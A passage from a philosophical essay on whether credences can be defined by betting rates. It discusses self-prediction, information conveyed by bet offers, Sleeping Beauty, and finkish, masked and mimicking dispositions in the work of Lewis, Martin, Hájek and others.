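| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | Yes |
| $1 | $6 | 0.17 | $5 | Yes |
| $95 | $100 | 0.95 | $5 | Yes |

She would also happily sell any of these tickets, because she could keep the money and stay at home. The last three bets are therefore fair for her in the technical sense, with ratios from 0.17 to 0.95.

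Very small stakes would solve the problem if Ann's mind were made up. No ticket with a net gain under $4 will get her to the party, so she would refuse all such tickets at any price, and her rate of 0 would match her near certainty that she will stay in. But when she is undecided, which is when her credence is most likely to lie somewhere in the middle, even a cent may determine whether she goes.

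Spohn concludes that people have no credences in the acts they are deciding about. He argues that such credences would play no part in the decision anyway, since a person chooses the act she likes best however probable it is. He accepts that the conclusion also applies to events that depend on those acts. Say Ann thinks a quarrel at the party has a probability of 0.7 if she goes and 0.2 if she doesn't. If her overall credence in a quarrel is 0.3, then her credence that she will go has to be 0.2, because 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.3. Anyone who says Ann has no credence in going must also say she has none in the quarrel.

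Rabinowicz finds a gap in the argument. Betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it, so Ann may doubt that she would go to the party even if she bought the ticket. If she puts the probability that she would go at 0.8, she should expect to lose $1.20 on the $10 ticket that pays $15 (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $10), and she should refuse it. But a larger prize removes the problem, because if the $10 ticket pays $60, she can expect to gain almost $35.

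With this repair, the argument proves too much, because it also applies to a party next month. An offer today would give Ann a motive to go and so raise her credence that she will. If credences have to be betting rates, she can't have any about her own future acts. Spohn is not much troubled by this. By his own account, when he says that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that the circumstances in which it would be best to wear them are unlikely, such as a temperature above 20 degrees or an offer of 1,000 marks. The offer of a large enough bet on his wearing shorts would be another such circumstance.

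Most philosophers are reluctant to give up credences about the future so easily. A defender of the betting interpretation can suppose that Ann forgets the bet as soon as she makes it and hears of it again only after the party, so it can't influence her. That situation is possible, but if Ann has to decide about the bet and the party at the same moment, she has no time to forget.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a conclusion close to Spohn's by a different argument. Since Ann prefers staying at home, she should be willing to pay up to the full stake for a ticket that pays if she stays in. She can buy it, stay in and get her money back, so her betting rate for staying in is 1. If that were her credence, she would be certain that she will stay in, and going to the party would no longer be an option for her. Levi infers that even if people have betting rates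 for the options they are choosing between, these rates don't express degrees of belief. Rabinowicz had objected that Ann may be willing to buy the ticket and stay at home without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Likewise, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that someone who considers the bet on its own, as if she had no control over what she will do, has stopped deliberating. He accepts that she can then have a credence about it.

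Neither side offers much support for the betting interpretation. If Ann has skipped the last nine parties, she has excellent evidence about the tenth, and it would be strange if everyone except her could have an opinion on whether she will go. It is more likely that she has an opinion and her bets fail to show it. According to *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Levi's arguments rely on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the arguments from betting and several other arguments.

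### What Ann can learn from an offer

Ann has no influence over the rain, so a bet on rain can change only her credence. Suppose her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3, and her neighbour checks the rain radar every evening. She thinks that if tomorrow is going to be wet, there is a 0.6 probability that he will ask to buy a rain ticket from her, a 0.2 probability that he will offer to sell her one, and a 0.2 probability that he will do neither. If tomorrow is going to be dry, she thinks the first two probabilities are swapped.

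He comes to the door and offers to sell. By Bayes' rule, her new credence in rain is the probability that it will rain and he offers to sell, divided by the total probability that he offers to sell:

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125

If he had asked to buy, it would have been

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

She will buy a $1 ticket from him only at 12.5 cents or less, and sell him one only at about 56 cents or more. There is no price at which she would both buy and sell, so by the definition she has no credence in rain, although her credence was 0.3 until he rang the bell. Taking the midpoint of the two prices doesn't recover that credence either, since it is about 34 cents.

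Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, finds the same pattern in a model of two people who start with different opinions about an event and each have some private information. Each will bet for or against the event if the odds are good enough, but prefers not to bet at a range of odds in between. Economists had explained this sort of reluctance by a dislike of unknown probabilities. Morris considers how much of it can be explained by people's suspicion of each other's information.

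Ann can also learn from the neighbour if she makes the offer and he accepts, as in de Finetti's test, where the customer picks the side. Thirty cents was a safe price for her to name when the customer knew no more than she did. It is not safe if the customer is the neighbour and he would still buy and sell with the probabilities above. If he buys, Ann has sold for 30 cents a ticket that she now values at 56 cents. If he sells, she has paid 30 cents for a ticket that she now values at 12.5 cents.

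Rabinowicz and Eriksson add two cases in which a person learns about herself. Ann may be fairly confident that she is not a gambler until she notices that she has accepted a bet on it. Someone who keeps offering bets that she loves risk gives herself some evidence that she does. Both cases are more controversial than the neighbour's offer because they depend on a disputed theory of rational choice.

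One could reply that nothing is wrong with Ann's bets, because her credence and the price she will pay both fall to 0.125 when the neighbour offers to sell. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, take this view of a similar case, in which someone knows that she will be offered a bet on heads only if a coin has landed tails. Once she gets the offer, her credence in heads drops, but it still matches her odds. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the theorist wanted to know what Ann believed before anyone offered her a bet. The definition was meant to cover people who have not been offered a bet, but it assigns them the betting rates they would have after an offer.

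### Forged money and undisclosed sides

In other cases the offer leaves the credence unchanged, but the betting rate still differs from it. Bradley and Leitgeb revise their coin example to produce such a case. The bettor is offered a bet on heads however the coin lands, but she knows that if it lands heads, someone will secretly replace her banknotes and the bookmaker's with perfect forgeries. She can't tell real notes from forged ones, so she learns nothing from the offer, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Yet she should not pay anything for the ticket, because she will lose real money if the coin landed tails and win only worthless paper if it landed heads.

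She should also be willing to sell the ticket at any price above 0, because she will pay in forgeries if she loses. Her betting rate is 0, as it was for extinction, and the same formula gives this result when *k* is 0. Money has kept its value this time, but the notes in this bet are worthless whenever she wins.

In a variant, the betting rate falls between 0 and the credence. If the coin lands tails, the bettor gets two real offers of a bet on heads, one after the other. If it lands heads, she gets one real offer and hallucinates another, and she can't tell which is which. On each occasion her credence in heads is 1/2. She assigns a probability of 1/2 to a real ticket that will lose, 1/4 to a real ticket that will win, and 1/4 to a ticket that doesn't exist. At a price of *q* dollars for a $1 ticket, she breaks even when (1 − *q*)/4 = *q*/2, so *q* is 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb argue that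 the mismatch arises in both cases because the size or existence of the bet is correlated with the outcome, and the bettor can't tell from the offer how large the bet is or whether it is real.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson think there is a less fanciful example of the same point, the bookmaker who tells the bettor which side of the bet she is on only after she has accepted it. Suppose that he has seen the radar too, and that Ann thinks he would be equally likely to propose these terms whether or not it was going to rain. Hearing them leaves her credence at 0.3. But she also thinks that he will make her the seller with probability 0.75 if it is going to rain, and the buyer with probability 0.75 if it is going to stay dry.

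At 30 cents, her expected loss is 35 cents if it rains, because she has a 0.75 probability of losing 70 cents and a 0.25 probability of winning 70. If it stays dry, her expected loss is 15 cents. Overall she expects to lose 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 15, or 21 cents. At a price of *q* dollars she expects to lose 0.15 + 0.2*q* dollars, so she expects a loss even if the tickets are free. She therefore refuses every bet, although she has a definite credence. A defender might say that she is still disposed to bet at 0.3 and that the bookmaker's terms merely mask the disposition, while the neighbour's offer is a fink, which takes the disposition away.

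### The condition for accepting a bet

Rabinowicz and Eriksson bring most of these cases under one condition. Assume that a dollar is worth the same to Ann whether or not A is true. She should then accept a bet on A if and only if the ratio of its price to its stake is no higher than

*P*(if I bet on A, A would be true | I have the chance to bet on A)

Here *P* stands for her present credences, before anyone offers her a bet, and the vertical bar means "given that". The chance to bet comes after the bar because she treats it as evidence. The bet itself is in the if-clause of a counterfactual because betting is something she might do, and she has to ask what would happen if she did.

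The bet on falling asleep can illustrate both parts. Ann's credence that she will be asleep by midnight is 0.95. Suppose she could bet on it only if her brother offered to sell her a ticket that pays $100 if she is asleep by then, and that he might do so because he has heard about a noisy party next door. Given an offer, her credence is 0.85. But if she then bought the ticket, she would also lie awake thinking about the money, and her credence, given the offer, that she would be asleep by midnight if she bought it is only 0.5. The most she should pay for the ticket is therefore $50, not the $95 or $85 that would match her other two credences.

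If Ann thinks that betting would have no effect on A, the expression reduces to *P*(A | I have the chance to bet on A). If she also thinks that the chance to bet is no evidence about A, it reduces to *P*(A). The bet reveals the credence we were looking for only when both conditions hold. The neighbour's offer meets the first but not the second. Both would hold if Ann knew that a machine was offering her tickets on rain at random. Rabinowicz remarks that theorists who identify credences with betting rates assume something like this, either a bookmaker without hidden motives or offers that come from a random mechanism. An uninformative offer from a bookmaker outside the world is much harder to imagine.

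The counterfactual in the condition comes from causal decision theory, on which a person should choose an act for what it would bring about. On evidential decision theory, she should consider how likely each outcome is given that she performs the act, even if the act doesn't cause it. The two theories give different verdicts on the bet on not being a gambler. Suppose Ann's credence that she is not a gambler is 0.9, but would be 0.6 given that she accepted a bet on it. Someone offers her a $1 ticket for 75 cents. On the evidential theory she should refuse, because people who accept this bet are quite often gamblers. On the causal theory she should accept, because one bet won't turn her into a gambler. So on the causal theory her betting rate matches her credence, and the example is no objection to the betting interpretation. The same is true of the woman who offers bets on her own love of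 risk. The bets on sleep and on the party are counterexamples on either theory, and so are the neighbour's offer and his acceptance of Ann's.

The difference between the theories also matters in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Bradley and Leitgeb had in mind when they devised their cases. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Suppose it is 1/2, and each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. On the evidential theory, buying the ticket now is evidence that she also buys it on any other waking, so she should expect to pay twice if the coin landed tails. She therefore breaks even at a price of 1/3 of a dollar. On the causal theory, buying now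 has no effect on whether she buys on the other waking, and she breaks even at 1/2 of a dollar.

Bradley and Leitgeb say that Beauty's odds differ from her credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson report a suggestion that Bradley and Leitgeb have tacitly assumed evidential decision theory. Draper and Pust are also unconvinced by Bradley and Leitgeb, and construct a new betting argument for a credence of 1/3 in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (2008).

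Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that even the acceptance condition is a simplification. While Ann is deciding whether to take the gambling bet, she may notice that she is strongly inclined to take it. She then has evidence about her character before she has done anything, and causal decision theory allows her to use any evidence she already has. Her credence that she is not a gambler may therefore fall while she deliberates, so she can't safely fix her rate in advance.

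A thermometer that fails above a certain temperature is still a good instrument if we know what that temperature is. Someone who holds only that bets measure credence can't defend them in the same way, because we can't list the subjects on which bets are reliable. Some kinds of interference affect only special propositions, such as those about a person's own acts, but almost any proposition could be one that somebody else knows more about.

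It is also hard to correct a distorted measurement. To work out Ann's credence of 0.3 from the 12.5 cents she will pay her neighbour, we need to know how likely she thinks he is to offer her a ticket if it is going to rain, and how likely if it isn't. These are credences too. If bets are supposed to define them, somebody has to offer Ann a bet on what her neighbour will do, and that offer may also change the credences it is meant to measure.

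## The conditional fallacy, with finkish and masked dispositions to bet

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope drew attention to a mistake in definitions of many kinds and named it the conditional fallacy. The definitions at risk have this form:

P is true if and only if R would be true if T were true.

P is the statement to define, T is a test, and R is its result. For Ann, P could be "her credence in rain is 0.3", T "someone offers her a payable bet on rain", and R "she bets at a rate of 0.3". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the fallacy, roughly, as ignoring that the truth of P may depend on the truth of T. If carrying out the test would change whether P is true, the result reflects a situation that the test has altered.

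The fallacy is easy to see in definitions that appeal to an ideal version of a person. Suppose that Ann ought to believe something if and only if she would believe it if she reasoned perfectly. Ann often makes mistakes and has plenty of evidence that she does. If she reasoned perfectly, she would presumably notice this and believe that she reasons perfectly. The definition therefore implies that she ought to believe this now, although it is false and her evidence is against it. The definition is meant to use Ann's ideal self to better judge her actual situation, but supposing that she reasons perfectly changes that situation.

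### What the betting definition implies

The betting definition has a similar consequence in worlds where someone does offer Ann a bet on rain. On the Stalnaker-Lewis account of counterfactuals, the closest world to any world is that world itself. So in a world with an offer, "she would bet at 0.3 if she got an offer" is true if she bets at 0.3 and false if she doesn't. By the definition, her credence in each of these worlds is therefore 0.3 exactly when she bets at 0.3.

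Now return to the actual world, where nobody has offered her anything. The definition makes her credence 0.3 if and only if she bets at 0.3 in the closest worlds with an offer. But in those worlds she bets at 0.3 exactly when her credence there is 0.3. The definition therefore implies:

Ann's credence is 0.3 if and only if it would be 0.3 if someone offered her a bet.

The same goes for every other number, so no offer would change Ann's credence. That conclusion is false, because the neighbour's offer to sell lowers her credence from 0.3 to 0.125.

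### Wires, glasses and a styrofoam dish

Philosophers have studied such failures most closely in the case of dispositions like fragility and solubility. Rudolf Carnap tried to avoid counterfactuals with the rule that if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether sugar that stays dry is soluble, much as the actualist version of the betting interpretation leaves out anyone who never bets. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine instead accepted a counterfactual analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis and rejects it as plainly false.

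The "if and only if" means that anything with the disposition would respond to the test, and that anything that would respond has the disposition. A counterexample to either claim refutes the analysis.

C. B. Martin's counterexample circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994. Call a wire live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to a machine, an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but it is dead as long as nothing does. On its reverse setting, the machine makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it, so the wire is live even though it would not conduct if touched.

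In an example from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, packing inside a fragile glass stops it from bending out of shape. If someone struck the glass, it wouldn't break, but it would still be fragile, because the packing doesn't change the glass itself. The packing masks the disposition by interrupting the process that would lead from the blow to the break.

Lewis's Hater of Styrofoam, an example he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, is a mimic. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. The Hater hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, though it isn't fragile.

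| Case | Has the disposition? | Would respond to the test? | Direction that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire that the machine would make live | No | Yes | Right to left |
| Live wire that the machine would make dead | Yes | No | Left to right |
| Fragile glass with packing | Yes | No | Left to right |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | No | Yes | Right to left |

Only the wire cases are strictly examples of Shope's fallacy, because the test changes the disposition only in those cases. Striking the packed glass leaves it as fragile as before, but the packing keeps it from breaking. A good test therefore has to leave the disposition unchanged and also make it show.

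One objection to Martin's example concerns timing. If the machine takes a moment to switch the live wire off, some current flows first, so the wire has responded after all. If the machine acts instantly, the example relies on a strange kind of causation. Lewis answers that many responses take time. If the response is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, the machine can work like a fast circuit-breaker, cutting the current off partway. Betting also takes time, and her neighbour's offer changes Ann's mind before she has settled on a price.

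Lewis also considers a fink that acts before the stimulus arrives, because it detects something that causes the stimulus. The objector can reply that when we suppose the stimulus to happen, we should hold the past fixed and not suppose its usual causes as well. This reply doesn't help the betting definition. With the past held fixed, the neighbour may have seen a wet forecast and be selling tickets on a whim, but Ann doesn't know that. She draws her conclusion from the offer, so her credence falls whatever he has seen.

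### Finks, masks and mimics among bets

The neighbour's offer to sell is a fink, at least if Ann was disposed to bet at 0.3 before he came. She learns something about the rain from the offer and loses the disposition before she can act on it.

A fink that removes one credence will usually supply another. Suppose a machine offers Ann tickets at random, so the offer is no evidence, but her brother reads her the forecast whenever she is about to bet. Today's forecast is for sunshine, which would lower her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.1. She would then buy or sell a $1 ticket at 10 cents. The definition therefore attributes to her a credence of 0.1, which she doesn't have, and fails to attribute the credence of 0.3 that she does have.

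A defender might insist that Ann, with such a brother, was never disposed to bet at 0.3. In a parallel case from Lewis, a sorcerer is fond of a glass and has resolved to harden it with a spell the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are certainly fragile. Lewis concludes that it must be fragile too, because he thinks a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself and on the laws of nature. Likewise, a woman exactly like Ann whose brother is out of town would bet at 0.3, and it would be odd to say the two women differ in how likely they now think rain is.

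This argument works less well for the neighbour's offer. Ann changes her price because of what she thinks he knows, and a duplicate of her would think the same. She is like a glass that hardens itself. Lewis thinks such a glass can still be disposed to break, but he concedes it may not be the best case for convincing a doubter.

A moral objection to gambling is a mask. A woman who thinks betting is wrong may have a credence of 0.3 in rain throughout and still refuse every ticket on it, so the left-to-right direction fails. A suspicious offer can have the same effect, as with the bookmaker who hides which side Ann is on. Her suspicion is a mask if it changes only her opinion of the bet, but it is a fink if it changes her credence in rain.

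Unlike the packing, which is separate from the glass, the woman's principles are part of her, and her exact duplicate would refuse the ticket too. It isn't obvious that she is disposed to bet at 0.3, or at any other rate, but it is much clearer that she has an opinion about rain. If she does have one, calling her objection a mask doesn't rescue the betting interpretation, because the objection hides her credence, which may not be a disposition to bet.

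An example of a mimic is a loyal football team owner who has to set a price in de Finetti's test. His credence that his team will win is 0.2, but he would be ashamed to name a price below 60 cents for a $1 ticket. If a customer sells him one at that price, he expects to lose 40 cents, but he thinks loyalty is worth the loss. He bets as if his credence were 0.6, so the right-to-left direction fails. A campaigner who accepts poor odds on a disaster to show how seriously she takes it would also bet as if her credence were higher than it is.

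Lewis suggests a way to deal with mimics, though he applies it only to some concepts. Perhaps "fragile" covers only things that break by a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't include being torn up by an angry man. Other concepts are less strict. HIV is called a lethal virus even though it kills people by leaving them open to other infections. A defender of the betting interpretation could try the strict approach and count only bets that come about in the standard way. In the owner's case, that presumably means naming 60 cents because he thinks his team has a 60 percent chance. But this condition mentions the credence that the bet was supposed to define.

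Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the appeal to finks and masks attractive but are uneasy about how many of them it needs. They can accept a wire with a circuit-breaker as an exception, but if bets regularly interfere with betting dispositions, they say, we may begin to doubt that the dispositions exist. Even if the dispositions exist, they no longer make credence observable, which was the reason for appealing to bets.

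The number of failures alone can't settle the matter. Shops routinely pack their most fragile goods, and nobody concludes that the goods are sturdy. But we have seen many unpacked glasses break, so we know what the packing prevents. The same is roughly true of Ann and rain, because she can sometimes bet with a stranger who knows no more than she does, but we have no comparable case for extinction.

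### Removing the mask from a bet on extinction

Ann's betting rate for human extinction is 0 even if her credence in it is 0.2, because the prize would be worthless to her if she won. If being offered a ticket gives her no evidence about extinction, her credence stays at 0.2 but doesn't show in her betting, so the worthless prize is a mask. It is also a mimic, because it makes her bet exactly like someone who is certain that humanity will survive.

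Lewis discusses a similar case of Saul Kripke's. Kripke imagined "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it, so no disc of that colour ever looks yellow to anyone. Lewis thinks the disc may still be disposed to look yellow, because it is the viewer who changes when the two meet. Here the test kills the person who should respond to it, whereas an offer of a bet on extinction leaves Ann alive to answer, with her credence intact. She is indifferent to winning only because she would be dead when the ticket pays.

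To remove the mask, we have to suppose that Ann could enjoy her winnings after humanity had died out. The usual way is to imagine an outside bookmaker, unaffected by human extinction, who takes bets on it and pays the winners. Ann must also believe that he will pay. If she thinks there is only a one in ten chance of that, most of the mask remains, and she will give at most 2 cents for a $1 ticket, even if a dollar from him would be worth as much to her as a dollar now.

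If she does believe in him, she has learned something extraordinary about the universe, and her credence in extinction may no longer be 0.2. She may think that beings who do business with humans are likely to protect them, and lower it to 0.05. Her friend Ben, who also started at 0.2, may suspect that a bookmaker would only bother with a species in real danger, and raise his to 0.5. Both reason sensibly, yet they now bet at different odds despite having started with the same credence. Supposing that they believe in the bookmaker removes a mask but introduces a fink, because the belief changes the credence that the bet was supposed to reveal.

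This exchange is the central difficulty for hypothetical bets on extinction. The prize must be worth something to Ann if humanity dies out, and supposing that it is must not affect how likely she thinks extinction is. With rain, an ordinary dollar satisfies both conditions. With extinction, it fails the first, and any prize that satisfies the first is likely to threaten the second. The packing in a glass is there by accident, and we can take it out without touching the glass. But Ann's winnings are worthless because of what extinction is. For a prize after extinction to be worth having, her world has to differ greatly from the one she thinks she lives in, and it has to differ in ways that bear on what extinction would mean and how likely it is. (Prepaid bets like Caplan's need no such supposition, but they depend on interest rates and on what money will be worth to the survivors.)

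We could ask Ann to suppose that the bookmaker exists and that her credence is the same as before. She would then bet at 0.2. Lewis reports Martin's warning that adding such a clause makes the analysis circular if what we have to hold fixed is the disposition itself. Ann would bet at 0.2 if she could collect and her credence were still 0.2, but we need to know her credence before we can write that conditional.

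We also cannot let the fink operate and then correct for its effect. As with the neighbour's offer, we would need to know further credences to make the correction. Here, those are Ben's credences about when an outside bookmaker would appear, and no bet he could collect on would reveal them.

### Do the counterexamples refute the definition?

Some philosophers deny that finks and masks refute the simple conditional analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. In their view, it is disposed to break when struck without the packing, and it would break then. Similarly, they hold that the live wire on the machine's reverse setting is disposed to conduct only in the machine's absence.

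Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, agrees with them about what the wire is disposed to do but adds that it is still live. Most writers treat "the wire is live" and "the wire is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it" as equivalent, but he holds that the first is true and that the second is false, as the simple analysis predicts. On his view, finks refute the simple analysis of everyday words like "live" and "fragile", but not of the longer "disposed to" phrase that philosophers use.

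The betting definition fails whether Hájek or Lewis is right, because on both views the counterfactual gives the wrong credence. If Hájek is right, Ann's credence is like being live, in that she has a credence of 0.3 in rain but is not disposed to bet at 0.3 when her neighbour makes the offer. If Lewis is right, she is disposed to bet at 0.3, but it is false that she would bet at 0.3 if her neighbour made the offer.

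Hájek also argues that ordinary chance is enough to refute the simple analysis. Suppose a fragile glass has a 90 percent chance of breaking when struck, and it survives a strike. It was false that the glass would break if struck, but the glass was still fragile. He calls a disposition minkish if a thing has it but might not display it when the stimulus comes. Credences may well be like this. If someone asked Ann for a price on rain, she might say 30 cents, or 28 if she was distracted. There is then no single price she would name, so by the definition she has no credence in rain, even though nobody has told her anything or given her a reason to refuse.

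In *The conditional fallacy*, Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006) instead trace part of the trouble raised by the counterexamples to the kind of conditional that philosophers use, especially to disputed rules of inference that go with strong centring, the principle that every world is closer to itself than any other world is. We used this principle above to derive that no offer would change Ann's credence, when we let what she does in a world with an offer determine what she would do there if she got one. They take finks as evidence about how we think with conditionals, and suggest looking for a "neighbourhood" conditional that lacks some of the usual properties. If such a conditional drops centring altogether, it could be true that a wire would conduct if touched even when it is touched and doesn't conduct, because nearby worlds without the machine might count too.

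Bonevac, Dever and Sosa returned to the subject in 2011 to answer David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who had argued that no single conditional can capture a disposition, partly because a sturdy object can have one weak spot and a fragile object one strong spot. Bonevac, Dever and Sosa replied that critics expect too much of counterexamples. Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases of people who have justified true beliefs but lack knowledge refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but they don't show that no other list of conditions could succeed. The three also argued that Manley and Wasserman's objection still relies on centring after careful repair, and that a slight variation on the objection defeats Manley and Wasserman's own proposal. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, nevertheless finds the case against single conditionals convincing.

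The point about Gettier is fair and applies to credence too. The neighbour and the loyal owner refute one definition by bets, but a more careful one might survive them. Giving up centring is a more serious problem, because half of the principle lets us infer, from "it would break if someone struck it" and "someone has struck it", that it breaks. Without this inference, Ann could get a payable offer, bet at 0.1, and still count as someone who would bet at 0.3 if she got one. Hardly any observation of her betting could then show that we had her credence wrong.

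We can also keep centring and change which worlds count as close. Suppose we analyse "the jar holds fewer than 50 coins" as "if the jar held exactly 10 buttons, it would hold fewer than 60 coins and buttons". This analysis fails if somebody plans to add 100 coins whenever the number of buttons changes. But if we stipulate that worlds with the same number of coins are always the closest, it can't fail. Logicians can prove that some ranking of worlds will do this for any statement that is true in at least one possible world and false in at least two.

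A defender could likewise stipulate that the closest worlds with an offer are those where Ann's credence is what it actually is. The definition would then be correct for rain and for extinction, but we would need to know her credence before we could say which worlds were closest. With rain, we can often avoid this stipulation by looking at worlds very like ours in which a machine offers her a ticket at random. A world where she is offered a prize that would be worth having after extinction is much less like ours, and we can't assume her credence there would still be 0.2.

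## Attempts to repair the definition with a better theory of dispositions

Philosophers who accept that finks and masks refute the simple conditional analysis have typically looked for a more sophisticated one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defender of the betting interpretation can borrow such an analysis, but it has to get two cases right. It should give Ann a credence of 0.3 in rain, even though her neighbour's offer to sell her a ticket would lower that credence to 0.125. It should also give her a credence of 0.2 in human extinction, even though she would pay nothing for a prize she couldn't collect.

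### Lewis and the state behind the bet

Lewis's repair in *Finkish Dispositions* starts from the idea that a disposition has a causal basis, a property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In a fragile glass, this is presumably its molecular structure. The sorcerer protects his glass by changing that structure. The glass would not break if someone struck it, but it would break if someone struck it and it kept its structure. Both conditionals can be true, because the second is about a more far-fetched situation than the first. Lewis builds his analysis on the second. For credence, it becomes:

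Ann's credence in A is *p* if and only if she has some intrinsic property B such that, if someone offered her a payable bet on A and she kept B until she had settled on a price, the offer and B would together cause her to bet at rate *p*.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. B must also be complete, meaning that it includes every intrinsic property of Ann's that helps cause her bet. Suppose she has no opinion on whether it will rain in Lima tomorrow, but if anyone offered her a bet on it, her brother would read her the Lima forecast and she would then bet at 0.1. Her wish to make money, which she already has, is part of the cause of that bet. Without the completeness condition, this wish could count as B, and the definition would imply that she now has a credence of 0.1 in rain in Lima. With the condition, the definition implies that she has no credence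 yet, because B must also include the opinion she would form after hearing the forecast.

The analysis seems at first to handle the neighbour's offer. Let B be whatever state of Ann's brain underlies her present opinion about the rain, her wish to make money and her ability to do sums. If the neighbour offered her a ticket and she kept B until she named a price, she would say 30 cents. She would have to ignore what she could infer from his offer, which would be unlike her, but the analysis allows far-fetched suppositions.

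The definition requires Ann to keep only B. Lewis rejects a simpler version in which the thing keeps its whole intrinsic character, because a glass that did so when struck would not bend or vibrate, and so would not break. Similarly, if nothing at all changed inside Ann, she would not even hear the neighbour's offer.

But Ann has other properties that she would keep. Before the neighbour comes, her credence in rain on the supposition that he offers to sell is already 0.125, and the offer doesn't change that conditional opinion. That opinion and the offer would together cause her to bet at 0.125, so she satisfies the analysis for 0.125 as well as for 0.3. Lewis accepts that a glass can be finkishly disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to break, because of some built-in protection. He calls this surprising but unobjectionable. The same kind of result is a serious objection to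 the analysis of credence, because Ann doesn't have two credences in rain. A defender could count only the disposition that she would lose, but people can also lose foolish habits when they are about to bet. If Ann said "fifty-fifty" about everything until real money was involved, this rule would give her a credence of 0.5.

The analysis fails in another way when the bet is on extinction. Ann would keep her opinion if someone offered her a ticket, but she would still pay nothing for it, so the analysis would give her a credence of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis's amendment deals with finks but not with masks or mimics. For example, a packed glass keeps its structure when someone strikes it, yet it doesn't break.

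We could instead suppose that the offer comes from an outside bookmaker who can pay Ann after extinction. Lewis's clause then helps, because it lets us suppose that she believes in the bookmaker but keeps her old opinion about extinction. She would then bet at 0.2. But she would also keep her old opinion that extinction has a probability of 0.05 if such a bookmaker exists, and that opinion would cause her to bet at 0.05. So the analysis again gives her two credences.

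The definition isn't circular merely because the inner state in this analysis looks very much like the credence we set out to define. The analysis describes that state by its effects, without using the word "credence", just as detectives can describe a burglar as whoever broke the window before they know who it was. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is its causal basis, as David Armstrong held, or the more abstract property of having some suitable basis, as Elizabeth Prior and her colleagues held. Lewis words his analysis so that he doesn't have to choose between these views.

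A definition by causal role is acceptable if it picks out only the right states. Setting the price of a bet is too narrow a role to do that. The loyal team owner's credence in a win is 0.2, but his opinion and his sense of shame would together cause him to name a price of 60 cents, and he would still have both when offered the bet. The reformed analysis therefore gives him a credence of 0.6. To exclude the shame, the definition must say what an opinion does besides setting a price.

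### Ruling out interference in advance

Choi and Gundersen keep the simple analysis and build the exclusions into the test. For example, they describe the packed glass as disposed to break when struck without its packing. A similar definition of credence would be that Ann's credence in A is *p* if and only if she would bet on A at rate *p* if someone offered her a payable bet on it under ordinary conditions, without finks, masks or mimics.

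This treats every kind of interference the same way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as an advantage over Lewis, who needs a separate device for each. Lewis makes corrections of this kind himself. He says that a poison is, more exactly, something disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote. He doubts that the difference between this description and talk of a masked disposition to kill is much more than a style of book-keeping. Choi argues that defenders of the simple analysis can correct for Martin's wires in the same way, which leaves Lewis without a reason for his reform. Busck Gundersen (2017), who is not the Gundersen just mentioned, considers various ways to protect Lewis's analysis from masks and mimics, and concludes that some fail and the rest threaten to make his amendments redundant. Schlosser, however, argues in *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions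 Revisited and Revised* that a reformulation of the analysis can easily avoid masks.

Critics usually object that a clause like "under ordinary conditions" or "other things equal" is empty. "If someone struck the glass, it would break, other things equal" may mean only that the glass would break unless it didn't. Likewise, everybody would bet on rain at 0.3 unless something made them bet at another rate. Some philosophers reply that the risk of emptiness is harmless, and others, including Choi, have tried to spell out the clause.

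In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn reviews the difficulties with specifying the conditions under which a disposition shows itself. Stephen Mumford noted that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could list them all as exclusions. He suggested requiring ideal conditions instead. Manley and Wasserman objected that a sheet of paper would then count as fragile, because it would break when dropped if conditions were ideal for its breaking. The same objection applies to bets. Conditions ideal for betting at 0.9 might include a gangster who insists on that price, and almost anyone would then bet at 0.9, whatever their credence. We need conditions that are ideal for showing Ann's credence, whatever it is, and we can't describe those without some idea of what a credence is.

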